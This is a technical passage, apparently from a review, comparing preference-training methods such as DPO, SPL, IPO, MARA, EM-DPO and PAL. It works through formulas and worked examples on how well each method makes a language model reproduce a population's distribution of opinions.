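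None of these tests compares a model with a population. The closest is a political questionnaire with 60 statements, to which each model gave 32 free-text answers that a judge placed on a four-point scale of agreement. SPL at α/β = 2 spread its answers more widely than DPO, but nobody compared that spread with real respondents' answers. Slocum and colleagues also tested calibration on TruthfulQA and MMLU, two sets of multiple-choice questions with right answers. When a calibrated model assigns 70% probability to its answers, it is right 70% of the time. Compared with the model before preference training, DPO worsened calibration, while SPL at higher settings improved it with similar accuracy. This is encouraging for reducing overconfidence, but it doesn't show whether a model would express each opinion as often as the public holds it.

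Slocum and colleagues prefer a setting between DPO and proportional shares because quality falls as α grows. The best setting for a capability can be very close to DPO. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models trained with DPO found a right answer within 128 attempts 49% of the time. With SPL, the rate was 58% at α/β = 1.1 and 43% at 1.2. A model trained at 1.1 would still answer "somewhat good" about 99.9% of the time on the European Union question. SPL can therefore match shares in principle, but not at the settings its developers found most useful.

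For a model that begins each answer with a belief label, as Yao and colleagues' models do, the formula suggests a simpler method. Raising a fully trained DPO policy to the power β gives π_ref^β × p, which is the SPL optimum at α = 1. A developer could therefore train with ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, sample the label from the label tokens only at a temperature of 10, and generate the rest of the reply at a normal temperature. This works only if training has reached the minimum of the loss. If training stopped early, a temperature of 10 would make the label shares too even.

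### The only regulariser that matches the scores

The proportional end of SPL, with α = 1 and β = 0, turns out to be more than one option among many. Xiao and colleagues considered every objective that adds some function R of an answer's probability to its score:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) + R(\pi(y\mid x))\big]$$

They asked which functions lead to preference matching, meaning that the best policy gives each answer the probability that the scores imply, e^{r(y)} divided by the sum of e^{r} over all answers. The answer is

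$$R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

where C₁ and C₂ may depend on the prompt. The two extra terms make no difference to the optimum. C₁ adds the same amount for every policy. In the average of C₂/π the probabilities cancel, which leaves C₂ times the number of possible answers. What remains is −log π, whose average is the policy's entropy.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose there are k answers with scores r_i and probabilities π_i that must add up to one. At the best policy, the derivative of the objective with respect to each probability has the same value, so

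$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{constant}$$

If the best policy matches the scores, then r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. The middle and last terms on the left are the derivative of πR(π), so that derivative equals −log π plus a constant. Integrating and dividing by π gives the formula. Conversely, the average of r − log π equals a constant minus the KL divergence of the policy from the matching policy. This average is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the two policies are the same.

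The entropy coefficient must be exactly 1, because any other weight sharpens or flattens the shares. Reinforcement learning researchers have long added entropy bonuses, but they tune the weight for performance. Xiao and colleagues also extend the theorem to functions that depend on the answer, such as the usual penalty, −β log(π/π_ref). This penalty has the required form only if β is 1 and the reference is uniform.

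The theorem assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, that training finds the optimum, and that people choose by the exponential rule behind the Bradley–Terry model. Xiao and colleagues derive different regularisers for other choice rules. Preference matching fits the policy to the scores, which may misrepresent the population. On the emissions question, it gives the current pace 38%, as DPO does at β = 1, although only 10% of people rank that answer first.

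### Why pure entropy produced gibberish

When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, with this regulariser, its text stopped making sense. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses from at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. The regulariser did much less damage to Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity was 7.15, compared with 5.48.

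The likely cause is the number of possible texts. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. The entropy bonus treats all strings alike, so even if as many as 10³⁰ were sensible, they would have to score about 147 points higher than nonsense to make up half of the output. No reward model learns a gap that large from comparisons between two readable replies. In ordinary RLHF the reference policy rules out nonsense, but the theorem requires removing that policy. This probably also explains part of the fall in quality that Slocum and colleagues saw at large α, where the reference policy's exponent, β/α, is small.

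Even if every string were readable, a belief would still gain probability by being easy to rephrase, because the theorem matches the probabilities of texts, whereas a survey counts beliefs. Suppose labellers choose by stance alone, and there are a hundred ways to say "somewhat good" but only ten to say "don't know". Preference matching gives every wording of a belief the same weight, so having ten times as many wordings makes "somewhat good" 93 times as common as "don't know" instead of 9.3 times.

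Xiao and colleagues fixed the gibberish problem by making the regulariser conditional. If the reference policy gives a response at least a threshold probability, the regulariser is −log π. Below the threshold, it is −log(π/π_ref), the ordinary penalty at β = 1. They prove that the best policy matches the scores among the responses above the threshold. The thresholds they tested, from 0.1 to 0.5, presumably apply to single tokens, since almost no full reply has a probability of 10%.

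To measure success, they generated two responses to each test prompt and calculated the preference split between them under the trained model and under the reward model. Their metric, preference matching divergence, is the average KL divergence between these two splits.

| Model and β | Standard RLHF | Best conditional version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
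| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 19% |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |

The conditional version did better in every row. The headline results fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT, but they come from different values of β. These experiments divide the learned scores by β, which is 0.1 for the OPT result. That result therefore measures closeness to scores multiplied by ten, which may no longer represent the labellers.

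Even the improved figures are far from a match. A model would score 1.57 if it always put all its probability on a response that the reward model gave a 21% chance. Some of this gap must come from differences in response length. The conditional models also wrote much longer replies (254 tokens on average instead of 108 for Llama at β = 1), and their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the new regulariser was meant to reward it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that training concentrated on responses above the threshold.

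That explanation suggests a weakness with minority opinions, since these are often answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Suppose a population splits 80–20 between two one-word answers, the reference policy splits 95–5, and the threshold is 0.1. The majority's answer is above the threshold and gets a weight of 0.8, while the minority's answer is below it and gets 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. The model then gives the minority's answer 1.2% of the time, compared with 1.3% under standard RLHF at β = 1.

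### Other divergences

If the KL penalty lets the reference's bias through, a different measure of distance might seem worth trying. The f-divergences are a large family of such measures, each defined by a convex function f. With any of them as the penalty, the best policy has the form

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. (The formula needs a small adjustment for functions that allow probabilities of exactly zero.) The reference multiplies the result whatever f is, so its bias survives. Xiao and colleagues add that the KL divergence is the only member of the family that matches the scores even when the reference is uniform and β is 1.

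The most popular alternative is the forward KL divergence, which measures the reference's distance from the policy instead of the reverse. It has a reputation for covering every peak of a distribution, because it becomes infinite if the policy drops an answer that the reference gives. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work later presented at the conference ICLR, showed that the best policy under this penalty is

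$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

with Λ chosen to make the total one. For an 80–20 split and a uniform reference, this gives the majority's answer 96.5% of the time at β = 0.1. The usual penalty gives 99.9999%, so the reputation has something to it. But the forward penalty still misses the target, and tuning β doesn't rescue it. An 80–20 split needs a β of 0.74 and a 60–40 split needs 0.97, so no single value works for a survey with many questions.

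Researchers disagree about how much the choice of divergence matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, argues that the field has neglected alternative f-divergences as a remedy for lost variety. GX-Chen and colleagues in effect argue that coverage depends mainly on β and on how the rewards compare with the reference model's probabilities. The two positions are compatible in the 80–20 example, where the divergence changes the amount of damage but β determines whether there is much at all.

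Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, use the forward direction differently. Their method keeps the usual penalty and adds a term that compares the model with a target distribution. Within each group of sampled solutions, the target gives each solution a share proportional to its exponentiated reward, and the added term is the average squared gap between these shares and the model's. On a set of hard optimisation puzzles, solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. The method is a problem for matching opinions because it calculates the model's shares from the average log-probability per token, to avoid favouring short texts. If two 100-token replies split 80–20 by that measure, the model is actually 4¹⁰⁰ times as likely to produce one as the other. The method can therefore preserve several solutions during training without making the model sample them in the target's proportions.

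### Identity Preference Optimization

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, keeps the KL penalty but replaces DPO's log-odds scores with the win rate itself, which cannot exceed 1. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Pr(y \text{ beats } y')\big]\right)$$

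Here τ plays the part of β, and μ is the distribution from which the competing answers come. The loss on each pair is a squared error:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

In IPO, each label pulls the log-ratio towards 1/(2τ) in favour of the winning answer. Conflicting labels average out, so an answer that wins a share q of its comparisons ends up with a log-ratio of (2q − 1)/(2τ). For an 80–20 split at τ = 0.1, the log-ratio is 3, so with a uniform reference the model gives the majority's answer 95.3% of the time. If the labels were unanimous, the log-ratio would be 5 and the model would still give the losing answer 0.7% of the time. This limit of 1/(2τ) prevents the infinite margins that DPO develops on small datasets.

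On the European Union question, IPO at τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference and evenly drawn competitors gives "somewhat good" 78%, "somewhat bad" 18%, "very bad" 2% and the other two answers about 1% each. Its total variation distance is 0.22, half of DPO's 0.44. A larger τ would bring it closer, but the right τ again depends on the split. It is 0.22 for an 80–20 split and 0.25 for a 60–40 split. When μ is uniform, the exponent is also an answer's Borda count, so IPO favours compromise answers as DPO does. On the emissions question, it would give the current pace the highest probability, 45%, though one person in ten ranks it first.

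### Equal coverage and proportional shares

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that variety is lost even when training works correctly, because a concentrated distribution maximises the objective. Researchers often attribute the loss to a failure of training, such as too little exploration. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common in reinforcement learning, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two answers about 10⁴³ times more likely if the reference model gives both the same probability. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay the same as in the reference model, and no value of β raises the relative probability of the rarer answer.

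To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. This is somewhat worse than the theory predicts, since the optimum would only have preserved the starting odds. Unless those odds were already extreme, the training process must have made the outputs less varied than they would be at the optimum.

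Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), rewrites the rewards. It sets a cut-off for good answers and picks as an anchor z the good answer that is most likely under the reference. Every good answer y then receives

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right]$$

MARA gives a good answer that is rare under the reference model a bonus that exactly cancels its rarity, so at the optimum all good answers are equally likely. In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers at nearly equal rates. On creative prompts, Qwen3-1.7B trained with the forward version gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 3.9 for the same algorithm without MARA and 4.0 before training. A reward model not used in training also scored its answers higher. Its answers still varied less in meaning, as measured by embeddings, than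 those of the starting model.

Equal coverage is the right aim for random numbers and probably for story ideas. On a survey question it has the same drawback as DivPO, since every acceptable answer would come out equally often. But the same algebra can also produce answers in proportion to their survey shares. If each answer's reward is β[log p(y) − log π_ref(y)], where p(y) is the answer's share in the survey, the reference cancels and the optimum is p. GX-Chen and colleagues don't propose this. It would require the survey's shares, which MARA doesn't need.

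### Dividing rewards by an answer's frequency

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path of training where GX-Chen and colleagues look at its end point. They consider a policy that picks among outcomes and follows the gradient of its expected reward. The log-odds of outcomes i and j then change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

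where a, the advantage, is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Each outcome's own probability multiplies its update. Of two equally good outcomes with positive advantages, the more common one therefore grows faster, and growing makes it grow faster still.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation, even when rewards are equal. The equation doesn't support a conclusion this strong. Once only equally rewarded outcomes are left, every advantage is zero and the probabilities stop changing, so full collapse between them needs sampling noise or some other cause. A KL penalty also adds terms to the equation, which is why the optimum in RLHF is spread over more than one answer. The mechanism is still a good candidate explanation for the extra damage in the test with 1 and 2.

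Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. The logit z_i, the number from which softmax computes the probability, then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k$$

The model's distribution stops changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. If the outcomes are the five survey answers and each reward is the share of the public that chose that answer, the rewards sum to 1 and the update for each answer is the public's share minus the model's. This is the same update as the calibration term in GDPO, but derived from reinforcement learning.

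A developer would have to exponentiate a reward model's scores before using them here. Adding ten points to every score makes no difference to DPO, but without this step it would turn rewards of 1 and 4 into 11 and 14, and change a 20–80 split to 44–56.

The method has an advantage over preference matching because it works on outcomes, and one outcome can cover many texts. In one test, a program moved across a grid towards two goals with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. After standard training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the program went to the goal with 35 paths almost every time, but after training with the corrected version it visited both at similar rates. If a classifier sorted replies by belief, a view with a hundred phrasings would have no advantage over one with ten.

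In Sinha and colleagues' language model tests, the share of all valid solutions that the model found rose from 16% to 44% on a task about cause and effect, and from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes. No test used opinions. Estimating frequencies could also be difficult, since the algorithm counts outcomes within small groups of samples. In a group of sixteen, an answer with an 8% share is missing about a quarter of the time, and when it appears, its estimated frequency is at least 6%. The method also doesn't extend to DPO, which takes no samples during training, or directly to reinforcement learning algorithms that learn a separate estimate of value.

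### Training on the shares themselves

If a developer has survey shares to put into a reward, there is a more direct use for them. The cross-entropy loss, the one that language models minimise when they learn to predict text, splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_b p(b)\log q(b) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here p is the public's distribution and q is the model's. The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the public's shares exactly, and no coefficient needs tuning. For the European Union question, the lowest possible loss is 1.21. A model that gives 99.98% to "somewhat good" would have a loss of at least 4, because it leaves only 0.02% for the answers that 44% of people chose.

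Training on individual respondents' answers gives the same loss on average as training on the percentages, since 56% of those answers are "somewhat good". Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on people's own answers therefore trains the model towards the right distribution.

With limited data, a model can still go wrong by memorising the training set. If each question appears with only one respondent's answer, the model will then put all its probability on that answer. The standard safeguard, stopping training when the loss on held-out questions stops improving, still works here. That loss is lowest when the model predicts the share of respondents giving each answer as well as it can, so training will stop at about the right place. With DPO, stopping by held-out loss does not ensure this.

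*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) applies direct training to a broad collection of tasks, Spectrum Suite, which it introduces to evaluate and improve three abilities: matching a distribution, covering the range of valid outputs, and adjusting to new information in the prompt. It reports that current post-training damages all three and that training on the collection improves them. It also presents its method as the first its developers know of to bring models closer to target distributions than pretrained models are. This is a more demanding comparison than GDPO's, whose reported gains were over a fine-tuned model. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models were closer to the public than their post-trained versions. Direct training can therefore do more than undo the harm from preference training, although a later round of DPO would concentrate the distribution again.

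### What data each method needs

The next table compares the methods on the European Union question, again with the reference policy that leans towards "somewhat bad". The distances come from the formulas for each method's optimum, on the assumption that comparisons occur in the survey's proportions. They do not account for the practical failures, such as gibberish.

| Method | Data required | Total variation from survey |
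|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | Comparisons | 0.44 |
| DPO, β = 1 | Comparisons | 0.24 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | Comparisons | 0.18 |
| SPL, α = 1 and β = 0.1 | Comparisons | 0.02 |
| Preference matching | A reward model trained on comparisons | 0 |
| MARA | A reward and a cut-off for good answers | 0.40 |
| Inverse probability scaling | The share of each belief, and a way to sort replies by belief | 0 |
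| Cross-entropy | The share of each belief, or individual people's answers | 0 |

IPO's distance of 0.18 is partly luck, because the reference model leans towards the runner-up, which offsets some of the sharpening. With a uniform reference model, the distance is 0.22.

On the emissions question, SPL and preference matching end up about 0.28 away from the distribution of people's first choices, even with a uniform reference, because the comparisons also include second choices. Training with cross-entropy on first choices still reduces this distance to zero.

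Comparisons have a practical advantage because developers already collect them for every kind of prompt. But a labeller comparing two answers to a contested question could instead say which of several stances they hold, with about as much effort. Their response would be a sample from the distribution that the model is supposed to match.

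## Giving each group or belief its own part of the model

A developer who has comparisons but no record of each labeller's stance can still try to fit a separate set of scores for each group of like-minded people and then combine the results. The outcome depends heavily on whether the developer combines the scores or the answers.

### Averaging scores and mixing answers

Let w_g be the share of the population in group g, r_g that group's rewards and π_g the best policy for that group alone. For a developer who averages the rewards, Shirali and colleagues give the best policy as the reference times the exponentiated average. Since each group's own policy has the same form, this is a product of the groups' policies:

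$$\pi_{\mathrm{avg}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_g w_g r_g(y)\Big) \propto \prod_g \pi_g(y)^{w_g}$$

A mixture of policies is a sum:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y) = \sum_g w_g\,\pi_g(y)$$

To sample from the mixture, a program picks a group at random in proportion to its share and answers from that group's policy, so it can produce an answer that only one group favours. The product of the policies favours answers that no group strongly dislikes, because a very low probability from one group lowers an answer's overall probability even if another group rates it highly.

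On the emissions question, suppose everyone gets a reward of 1 from their first choice, 0.9 from their second and 0 from their last. With a uniform reference, the two approaches give very different results.

| | Faster cuts | Current pace | Slower cuts | Total variation from first choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0 |
| Averaged rewards, β = 0.1 | 1.5% | 97% | 1.5% | 0.87 |
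| Mixture, β = 0.1 | 34% | 32% | 34% | 0.22 |
| Mixture, β = 0.01 | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.00 |

At β = 0.1 the mixture keeps both peaks but still overstates support for the current pace. People who want faster cuts like their second choice nearly as much as their first, so their group's policy produces it 27% of the time. Lowering β removes this error by sharpening each group's policy. Sharpening does a lot of harm in a single model, but it helps here because everyone in a group has the same first choice.

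Real groups are seldom so united. Suppose 60% of a population belongs to a group that favours a policy by 60 to 40, and the rest to a group that favours it by 55 to 45, so overall support is 58%. If a developer trains a DPO model for each group at β = 0.1 from a neutral reference, the two models generate supportive answers 98% and 88% of the time, and the correctly weighted mixture does so 94% of the time. Splitting the population barely helps because most of the disagreement is within the groups.

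Wrong weights can also spoil a mixture of perfect policies. If 80% of people unanimously want one answer and 20% another, mixing the two policies equally produces a 50–50 split. In general, with P_g for the true distribution in group g and ŵ for the weights used,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}) \;\le\; \sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{TV}(P_g,\pi_g) + \mathrm{TV}(w,\hat w)$$

The bound is zero only when every group's policy and all the weights are correct, though a mixture can still match the overall distribution by luck if its errors about different groups cancel. GDPO is also a mixture, but its components are beliefs rather than groups of people. Its weights are the survey's shares, and no component contains any disagreement about the stance, an advantage that mixtures over groups of people lack.

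### Finding hidden types with EM-DPO

Often nobody knows which group a labeller belongs to. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, infer the group from the labeller's choices. Their method, EM-DPO, adapts expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for data with a missing label. It assumes each labeller has one of K hidden types, where the developer chooses K.

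Training starts with K copies of the fine-tuned model, one per type, and an estimated share η_k of 1/K for each. It then alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability γ that labeller i is of type k, given all of that labeller's choices:

$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_{i,j})}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice}_{i,j})}$$

Here P_k is the probability of a choice under the DPO scores given by type k's policy. The second step sets each η_k to the average of γ over labellers and trains each policy with DPO, weighting each labeller's comparisons by γ. The steps then repeat, with better policies producing better assignments.

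Suppose there are two equally common types of labeller, each with its own policy, and the first policy gives each of a labeller's choices a probability of 60% while the second gives it 40%. After one comparison, the labeller is 60% likely to be of the first type. After five, the probability is 88%, and after 32 it is over 99.99%. If the policies started as identical copies, every labeller would be assigned equally to every type and the policies would never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore begin from a rough clustering of labellers, and they warn that the procedure remains sensitive to this choice.

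EM-DPO needs either many comparisons linked to each labeller or questions that offer three answers instead of two. Suppose half the population scores faster cuts, the current pace and slower cuts at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half scores them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody had a preference. But if each person picks one of the three, the extremes get 44% each and the current pace gets 12%, whereas people without preferences would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use an econometrics theorem to show that one three-way choice per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences, provided that rewards are linear in known features and the answers shown vary enough.

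An experiment tested this on personality statements, with one choice per simulated person and two types of people whose tastes were exact opposites. When people chose among three options, EM-DPO ordered 58% of test comparisons correctly for each type. When they chose between two, it ordered 52% correctly for one type and 55% for the other. Models trained with the true types reached 76% and 77%, so the third option helped but left most of the gap.

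A second test used GlobalOpinionQA, with 1,500 simulated training users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each user answered 32 questions, with answers drawn from their country's survey distribution. Averaged over the four countries, EM-DPO was 73.5% accurate, compared with 73.0% for a single DPO model. Its average margin was 1.38, well above the single model's 1.03 and higher even than the 1.11 of models trained with the true country labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO found structure within the countries. This is possible, but overconfidence would also raise margins without raising accuracy. The scoring also favours EM-DPO, because each country is scored using whichever policy suits it best.

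Neither test compares the answers with a population's shares. A developer could try to match those shares by sampling a type with probability η_k and answering from that type's policy. But because each policy comes from DPO, it will still overstate the majority view wherever people within the type disagree. For example, Mexicans split 84% to 13% on a question about using the army against drug traffickers, with 3% giving no opinion, so even a perfectly identified "Mexican" type would contain that disagreement.

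### Ideal points and sets of rewards

Sorting people into a few types ignores those in between. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, use the ideal-point model from psychology, which places answers and people in the same space and assumes that a person prefers the nearer of two answers:

$$\Pr_i(l \text{ beats } r) = h\big(\lVert f(x_r)-f(a_i)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(x_l)-f(a_i)\rVert^2\big), \qquad a_i = \sum_k w^{(i)}_k p_k$$

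An existing language model represents the two answers as lists of numbers, x_l and x_r, and f is a learned transformation that makes distances reflect people's judgements. The function h rises with the difference between the answers' squared distances from a person's ideal point, and exceeds one half when l is nearer. Each person's ideal point a_i is a weighted average of K shared prototypes p_k. Only the weights differ between people, so the model can estimate a new user's ideal point from a few comparisons.

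PAL needs comparisons linked to individual users, and it produces a reward function for each user, not a distribution of answers. To get a distribution, a developer would have to draw users at random and generate an answer that suits each of them. For a new user with no recorded choices, Chen and colleagues suggest the average of the known users. Using that average instead of sampling users would bring the compromise back. If faster cuts, the current pace and slower cuts lie at −1, 0 and +1 on a line, the average member of a polarised public is at 0 and prefers the current pace.

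In experiments, PAL's benefit depended heavily on the data. When the researchers added colour filters to a set of images and gave two groups of users opposite tastes in filters, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices and a single reward model predicted 75.4%. On real comparisons of Reddit summaries, PAL scored 59.7% with five prototypes and 59.3% with one. Chen and colleagues attribute the small difference to how such datasets are collected. Labellers follow a strict rubric, and the summary project kept only those who agreed well enough with its researchers, so a model can't learn the disagreement that this screening removed.

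*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not use user identities. It looks for a small set of weighted reward functions that reproduces the votes on every pair of answers. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, reward functions with 70% of the weight should score that answer higher. The paper calls such a set pairwise calibrated. The method requires votes from several people on each pair.

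Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP), but an approximately calibrated set can be small. As in a poll, the preferences of k randomly chosen people give each vote share with a mean squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 reward functions can bring the typical error down to ten percentage points. In practice, Halpern and colleagues train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, readjust the weights and repeat.

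The experiments used sets of eight models, trained from Llama-3-8B on four public datasets. Two to four models were often enough to beat the best possible single reward function, and the gains faded after about six. That baseline is easier to beat than it sounds because it must predict 100% for one side of every pair, so on a pair that splits 70–30 it is off by 30 points by definition. A single ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model can predict 70%.

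To serve a divided population, a developer would train a policy on each reward function and sample among the policies by weight. Even with perfect calibration, this may not give the right shares, because pairwise comparisons don't determine first choices. On the emissions question, a calibrated set of reward functions could rank the current pace first anywhere from 10% to 55% of the time. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest collecting rankings or choices from larger sets. They also prove that a developer can remove "outlier" reward functions with a bounded loss of calibration. This makes sense as a safety measure, but outliers are defined by how often they disagree with the population, and a sincere minority may also disagree with it often.

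### Proportional shares from anonymous pairs

Kim and colleagues start from the same anonymous pairs and try to guarantee every group something. Their policy makes each answer's probability proportional to u_i, its lowest win rate against any rival, which is also the upper limit on its share of first choices, w_i:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}, \qquad \frac{\pi(y_i)}{w_i} \ge \frac{1}{\sum_j u_j}$$

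The inequality holds because the true share w_i can't exceed u_i. A developer can calculate the guarantee from the comparisons without knowing the shares. With only two answers, the limits equal the true shares, so a population split 80–20 gets an 80–20 policy.

Kim and colleagues judge voting rules by four axioms. Monotonicity requires that moving an answer up in people's rankings never lowers its probability. Pareto efficiency requires the policy to favour one answer over another when everybody does. Population-proportional alignment requires each answer's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Population-bounded manipulability limits, according to a group's size, how much probability the group can win for its favourite by lying. Their policy satisfies all four axioms, while RLHF without a penalty and Nash learning from human feedback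 (NLHF) fail both population axioms. Picking a random person and giving that person's favourite answer would satisfy all four perfectly, but nobody can do this with anonymous pairwise comparisons.

The earlier example illustrates the manipulation axiom. In it, supporters of answer 2, who make up 45% of the population, win the Borda count by pretending to rank answer 1 last. Under Kim and colleagues' policy, honest rankings give answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 44%, 36% and 20%. The same lie changes these to 30%, 45% and 25%, so the liars' answer gains nine percentage points and exactly matches their share of the population.

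A developer may still want the answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote, known as the Condorcet winner. No rule can always choose that answer and also guarantee each group a fraction of its share, because giving one answer all the probability leaves none for the rest. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise that multiplies each u_i by exp(κu_i) before rescaling. (They write κ as β, but it is not DPO's β.) On the emissions question, the current pace gets 38% at κ = 0, 62% at κ = 10, and over 99.9% at κ = 100.

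They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, using 100,000 sampled comparisons. The win rate here is the chance that a person prefers the policy's film to a random one, and they measured proportionality as in their colour test.

| Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, κ = 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Kim and colleagues, largest κ | 78% | 0 |
| RLHF | 78% | 0 |
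| NLHF | 77% | 0 |

Strategic lying gained a group 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF, but less than 0.1 under the new method at κ = 1. A proportionality of 0.49 means that every film got at least about half its proportional share, which is well above the guarantee of 0.26 implied by the average upper limit but still far from the full share.

The trade-off was harsher for a language model fine-tuned on the favourite-colour questions. Raising κ from 0 to 1 increased the win rate from 62% to 84% but reduced proportionality from 0.09 to 0.0003. The method needs two stages of training and about as much compute as RLHF.

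Free text is also difficult because the formula treats different wordings of the same belief as separate answers. Suppose the options on the emissions question include two wordings of "cut faster" that people like equally. Each wording has an upper limit of 45%, so together they get 47% of the answers, while "slow down", which has as many supporters as "cut faster", gets 24%. To avoid this, a developer would have to group replies by belief before applying the formula.

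### Protecting the worst-served group

Some methods also model groups separately but have a different aim. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) learns several reward models by expectation–maximisation, then trains one policy to maximise the lowest group reward. *MPO* (2025) describes the resulting policy as prioritising the worst-performing reward.

Such a policy ignores the size of the groups. If 90% of people are satisfied only by one answer and 10% only by another, the policy that maximises the lowest satisfaction gives each answer half the time. That is fair in one sense, but it puts each answer 40 percentage points away from its share of the population. The rule also doesn't reliably preserve variety. With the rewards used above for the emissions question, the model would always answer "keep the current pace", because that gives everyone a reward of at least 0.9.

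Group Robust Preference Optimization adapts DPO to minimise the loss of whichever group has the largest loss. (It shares the abbreviation GRPO with an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.) In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues put the group's name in the prompt and give more weight to groups on which the model has done badly so far. They trained Gemma-2B on opinions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the IPO version of the method. Compared with ordinary IPO, it lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and narrowed the gap between countries. Ramesh and colleagues note that protecting the worst-served group often worsens results for the average or best-served group, and that the method helps little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

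Because the prompt names the country, this model can give different answers for different countries. A developer could build a mixture by sampling countries by population. But the preferred answer in every training pair was the country's most popular option, so each component of the mixture would target that option and leave out minority views within the country.

Chidambaram and colleagues also end with a fairness rule that merges EM-DPO's policies into one. The rule minimises the largest regret, which is the reward a group loses by not having its own best policy. Regret has an advantage over the lowest reward because the constants in each group's rewards that comparisons can't determine cancel out. On GlobalOpinionQA, the worst group's regret was 1.73 for the merged policy, 3.18 for a single DPO model and 3.54 for sampling the separate policies equally. Equal sampling resembles the mixture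 a developer would use to preserve each group's share, so preserving shares can leave the worst-off group with much more regret than the merged policy does.

### Combining demographic perspectives

All these methods learn from people's preferences. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues published Demographic Pluralism, which uses no opinion data and doesn't retrain the model. For a given question and country, a language model selects which of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant, in addition to age and gender. A program forms every combination of these attributes and multiplies their shares in public statistics to estimate each group's size. If 20% of people are over 65 and 30% have a degree, the program estimates that 6% are graduates over 65, although older people may be less likely to have a degree. A language model then removes implausible combinations.

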